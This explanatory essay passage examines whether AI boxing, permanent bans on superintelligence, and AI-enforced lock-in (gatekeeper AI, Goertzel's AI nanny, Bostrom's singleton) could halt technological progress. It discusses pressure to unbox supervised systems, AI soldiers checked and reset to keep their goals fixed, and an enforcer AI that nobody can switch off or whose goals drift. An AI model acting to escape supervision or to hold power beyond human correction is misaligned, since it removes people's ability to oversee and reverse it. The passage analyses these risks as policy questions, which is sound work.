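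*Superintelligence 15* warns that closely supervised systems may be too slow to compete with autonomous ones, particularly if the supervision mainly guards against unlikely disasters. On the figures in the earlier table, a laboratory that spent most of its time on experiments would gain little by dropping a 10% checking step, but a company whose work was 99% thinking could go from 9 times to 91 times its old speed by doing so. AI research and software are closer to the second case, so the developers of the most powerful systems would have the strongest reasons to unbox them.

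Research is already moving away from strict separation. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the "early shoots" of systems that form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and plan the next round from the results. People could still supervise such a system, but it would act on its answers without waiting for a person to approve each one. Bengio's own organisation, LawZero, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is working on ways to build agents from its predictor. Bengio told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he believes this is possible without giving up the safety guarantees. Critics replied that rival systems are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

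A single company or country with a large lead could keep its system boxed without falling behind. Rivals bound by a treaty could do the same, but a treaty on boxing would be harder to enforce than a ban on training. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much power a data centre uses. To verify that a system was boxed, they would also have to know what the chips were running and whether people had really checked the answers before acting on them.

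## Could lock-in end technological progress?

If people can later lift a limit on AI, most of the progress it holds back is only delayed. Lock-in would prevent them from lifting it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as the point at which some important feature of humanity's long-run future stops being very uncertain. Examples include human extinction and a world government whose laws nobody could ever change.

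Most of what people might lock in would not stop research, and only a general limit on technology would end progress directly. A permanent ban on superintelligence would leave medicine, energy and tool AI legal. A ruling group could hold power forever and still fund science. A fixed set of values might demand progress, forbid it or not affect it. For example, a permanent commitment to elections would not slow any laboratory, but a rule that only people may do paid work would slow many.

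However, limits on one technology can spread to others. To maintain a ban on superintelligence forever, its enforcers might also have to stop the development of faster chips, brain emulation and strong genetic enhancement, because each could lead to minds far beyond today's.

### Who would enforce the limit?

In three of the scenarios in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which Conn summarises, something prevents superintelligence without destroying humanity. The first is the gatekeeper, a superintelligent AI that people build to prevent any other superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Robots slightly less intelligent than people are common in this world, yet technological progress is "forever stymied". This is hard to reconcile with the robots' abilities, because if they could do most of a researcher's tasks, they should speed up research a great deal. Progress would stop only if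 most remaining inventions might help someone build a second superintelligence, or if the gatekeeper were extremely cautious in judging which ones might.

In the "1984" scenario, people enforce the lock-in. A surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research but could go on funding other science. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, while its government was still suppressing genetics. A state like that can advance quickly in the fields its rulers want and fall decades behind in others.

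Reversion, the option that gives up the most, would return people to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish, the American religious communities that reject much modern technology. Without electricity, there would be no AI research to police, but someone would still have to stop people from rebuilding power stations. The Amish can do without an army because they live in a country that has one. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan, while isolated, almost completely suppressed guns for a time, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Historians dispute how complete the suppression was. Unless the whole world reverted together, the first group to defect would have an enormous advantage.

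In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary limit on technology. His "AI nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, help to end disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People would use the time to learn how to create a superintelligence that respected their values. If they succeeded after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but Goertzel thinks the delay would matter little if nobody was dying.

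Medicine would probably advance faster under the nanny than under any of Tegmark's three limits, but an AI smarter than people would do much of the research.

Bostrom's "singleton" is a broader idea. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thinks one will probably form eventually.

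A singleton, a single authority that governs everyone, might not limit research at all, but nothing outside it would correct its mistakes. When one country stagnates today, others overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and its reformers can point to richer neighbours. None of this could happen under a singleton.

| Arrangement | Who enforces the limit | How long it could last | Research that survives |
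|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligent AI | Indefinitely | Anything that could not lead to a rival superintelligence |
| "1984" | A human surveillance state | As long as the state survives | Most fields outside AI, if the rulers allow them |
| Reversion | Custom, or whoever stops people rebuilding | Until some group defects | Very little |
| AI nanny | A mildly superhuman AI | 200 years, possibly renewed | Medicine, production and work on safe superintelligence |
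| Singleton | Any supreme world authority | Possibly for ever | Whatever the authority permits |

### Why human institutions decay

No government has yet kept its goals fixed for even a few thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues give four main reasons. Foreigners intervene, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. New technology favours new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. A regime's own soldiers or subjects may also overthrow it.

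The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, loyal soldiers would do more than immortal leaders to keep a regime in power.

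Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI able to do any job as well and as cheaply as a person could remove all four causes of decay, even if it isn't superintelligent.

The first is to preserve the goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought about new problems. An institution could instead store whole artificial minds that understood its purpose, and start a fresh copy for each hard case. Keeping several copies could prevent copying errors from accumulating. If each stored copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. The copies would have to be far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

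The second step is to make sure those who carry out orders share the regime's goals. AI soldiers and officials could replace human ones, so a mutiny would no longer threaten the regime. Other AI systems would test them in simulated crises, inspect their internal workings and often reset them to an earlier state that had passed the tests.

The third step, defeating opponents, assumes that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. It would then have the resources to watch anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction or a rival power, or escape into space.

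In the extreme case, a separate AI would watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting hardware roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8.2 billion people around the clock would cost about $720 trillion a year, about six times the world's output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would be about 6% of output, two to three times what governments now spend on their armed forces. Much less surveillance would probably be enough.

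Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are more confident about millions because a civilisation could last that long on Earth even if it stagnated completely. An institution that was very afraid of its values changing might deliberately halt technology and philosophy to keep unfamiliar questions from coming up. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that purely technological progress would do much to change an AI's values, so the institution would not have to do this. A civilisation that never progressed also could not leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

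### A ban that may need what it bans

A permanent ban on advanced AI is therefore likely to lapse if people enforce it by themselves. The most durable way to enforce it may be to use advanced AI.

Even a small yearly risk of failure makes a ban unlikely to last over long periods. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Governments can restore most laws after a lapse, but they might be unable to restore this ban if somebody had built a superintelligence in the meantime.

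The risk may also grow as technology advances. Goertzel argues that people will need less money and skill to do great damage, and that regulators will fall further behind. He expects that if the United States gave up a powerful technology, China and Russia would take advantage rather than do the same. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would welcome a decision to keep postponing strong AI until it is safe, but he thinks history gives little reason to count on one.

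If the enforcers use advanced AI, they have a power they deny to everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of the coming decades, and recommends spreading data centres across several democratic countries. The enforcers could also use these systems to work on medicine or energy, so progress would stop only if they chose to stop it.

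#### Could people keep a ban by themselves?

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent for holding back a technology without a world government. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and 30 years later nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. But a cloned baby offers a state no military advantage and a company little profit, whereas advanced AI seems likely to offer a great deal of both.

Technology less capable than advanced AI might also be able to enforce lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI well below human level in some respects, or the right mix of other technologies, could be enough for extreme stability. Bostrom mentions reliable lie detection and mind control. A state like the one in Orwell's *1984*, with narrow AI to sort through its recordings, could therefore outlast any past dictatorship. But it would still depend on human officials, who could change their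 minds.

A limit might last even without an enforcer, because nobody would be left who could break it. In the earlier worked example, a research workforce that shrinks 1% a year never doubles today's level of technology. If such a workforce could not build human-level AI, a ban on it would need no enforcement, but most other radical technologies would probably be out of reach too.

#### Could AI really keep one for ever?

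Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a goal reliably, so the enforcer might itself become the disaster it was meant to prevent. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigns itself, and that his nanny would be built not to redesign itself in this way. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the AI could be human-level and a dominant institution without competitors could accept slow and expensive safeguards.

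These replies show that an AI enforcer may be easier to make safe than a superintelligence that improves itself, but not that it would be safe enough to trust with the world. Goertzel answers only "Oops" when an imagined critic asks what happens if someone notices a fatal flaw just after the nanny takes charge.

An AI acting in a changing world must keep learning, and what it learns could alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the less certain part of their case. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called his own main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it mainly covers whether lock-in would be feasible, with little on how likely anyone is to bring it about. The largest practical obstacle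 may come at the start, when rival powers would have to agree on the institution or one of them would have to defeat the rest.

### Lost years and lost futures

For someone who cares about the very long run, a permanent halt to progress is far worse than a delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that if humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most cautious estimate. But he concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades.

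If the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years, a delay of d years loses d / 1,000,000,000 of it. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when d is 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gives. By the same reasoning, a 200-year pause would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.00002 percentage points.

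This depends on counting distant lives as much as present ones. If each year were worth 0.1% less than the one before, one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten years. Bostrom also notes that people who care mainly about those already alive have to weigh safety against speed, a problem he returned to in 2026.

A permanent halt to progress would prevent nearly everything civilisation could otherwise achieve in the future. In the same paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". As Goff (2025) explains, Bostrom's later classification includes permanent stagnation, in which civilisation survives for a long time but never gets close to what is physically possible. Reversion would clearly qualify if it lasted. A permanent ban on superintelligence would qualify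 only if people could not get close to those physical limits by other means.

The forum essay *Existential risk is badly named* separates stagnation from extinction, because most ethical views give strong reasons to prevent extinction, while the case against stagnation depends more on what people think the future is for. People in a stagnant world might live well, but Bostrom's definition still counts their world as a catastrophe because of what it never achieves.

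The definition of existential catastrophe is unsettled. One question Greaves (2023) raises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* is whether the term should refer to lost potential or lost expected value. The answer affects whether a ban on superintelligence could qualify. Suppose a democratic world adopts such a ban and keeps the power to reverse it but almost certainly never will. That world still has its potential, but it may have lost an enormous amount of expected value.

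### Pausing to reflect

Some philosophers want a long pause because the stakes are so high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this the long reflection. William MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) because he fears that whoever is powerful when advanced AI arrives could lock in their own values before anyone has found out where those values are wrong. Past societies were confident that slavery was acceptable, and people today are probably making some comparable moral mistake.

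Speed makes such errors more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy's judgement that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban Missile Crisis if it had had only 24 hours to decide. Decisions about who owns the resources of space, or what rights digital minds should have, could be harder to reverse than most of those the Kennedys faced.

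Ord would let research continue during the reflection. He expects people to keep pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice, and many to take little interest in the philosophy. After 200 years of research without advanced AI, technology in the earlier worked example would have improved about 12-fold if the research workforce grew 4% a year, 2.3-fold if it stayed constant and 1.8-fold if it shrank 1% a year. Only the 12-fold improvement would look like rapid progress to the people living through it.

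The main worry is that the pause would never end. Finnveden and colleagues point out that lock-in could happen in stages. A government might secure enough stability to last a few decades, then find it easy to add more because it had already built the inspectorates and the surveillance. An end date helps less than it seems to, because it can be extended repeatedly. Britain's income tax began in 1799 as a temporary measure to pay for a war, and it still expires every April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament always does. Goertzel suggests that if people had not solved the problem after 200 years, they might relaunch the AI nanny for another 200. If they had a 90% chance of renewing it each time, the pause would last 2,000 years on average. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), includes a version designed to prevent superintelligence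 "eternally".

How much this worry should count depends on how much safer the pause makes the world. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that a pause would cut the risk to 10% but has a probability q of becoming permanent. If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, the pause improves the odds only when

(1 − q) × 0.9 > 0.8

so q must be below about 11%. If a stagnant but comfortable world is worth half as much as the best future, q can be as high as 25%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q, and it probably differs greatly between a treaty that several powers can leave and an AI that none of them can switch off.

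A pause therefore needs a way to end that its enforcers cannot block. MacAskill accepts that this is paradoxical, because people would have to lock in some institutions to avoid locking in anything worse. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. Its designers would still have to decide who votes, and if digital minds could vote, anyone who could copy them could create a majority.

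Bostrom's remedy for a stagnating singleton is to preserve different societies inside it, so that each can see what the others lose because of their rules. This could work well for limits on medicine, energy or genetic enhancement, which one region could relax while the rest watched, but it would not work for a ban on superintelligence, because a single region that relaxed the ban could end it for everyone.
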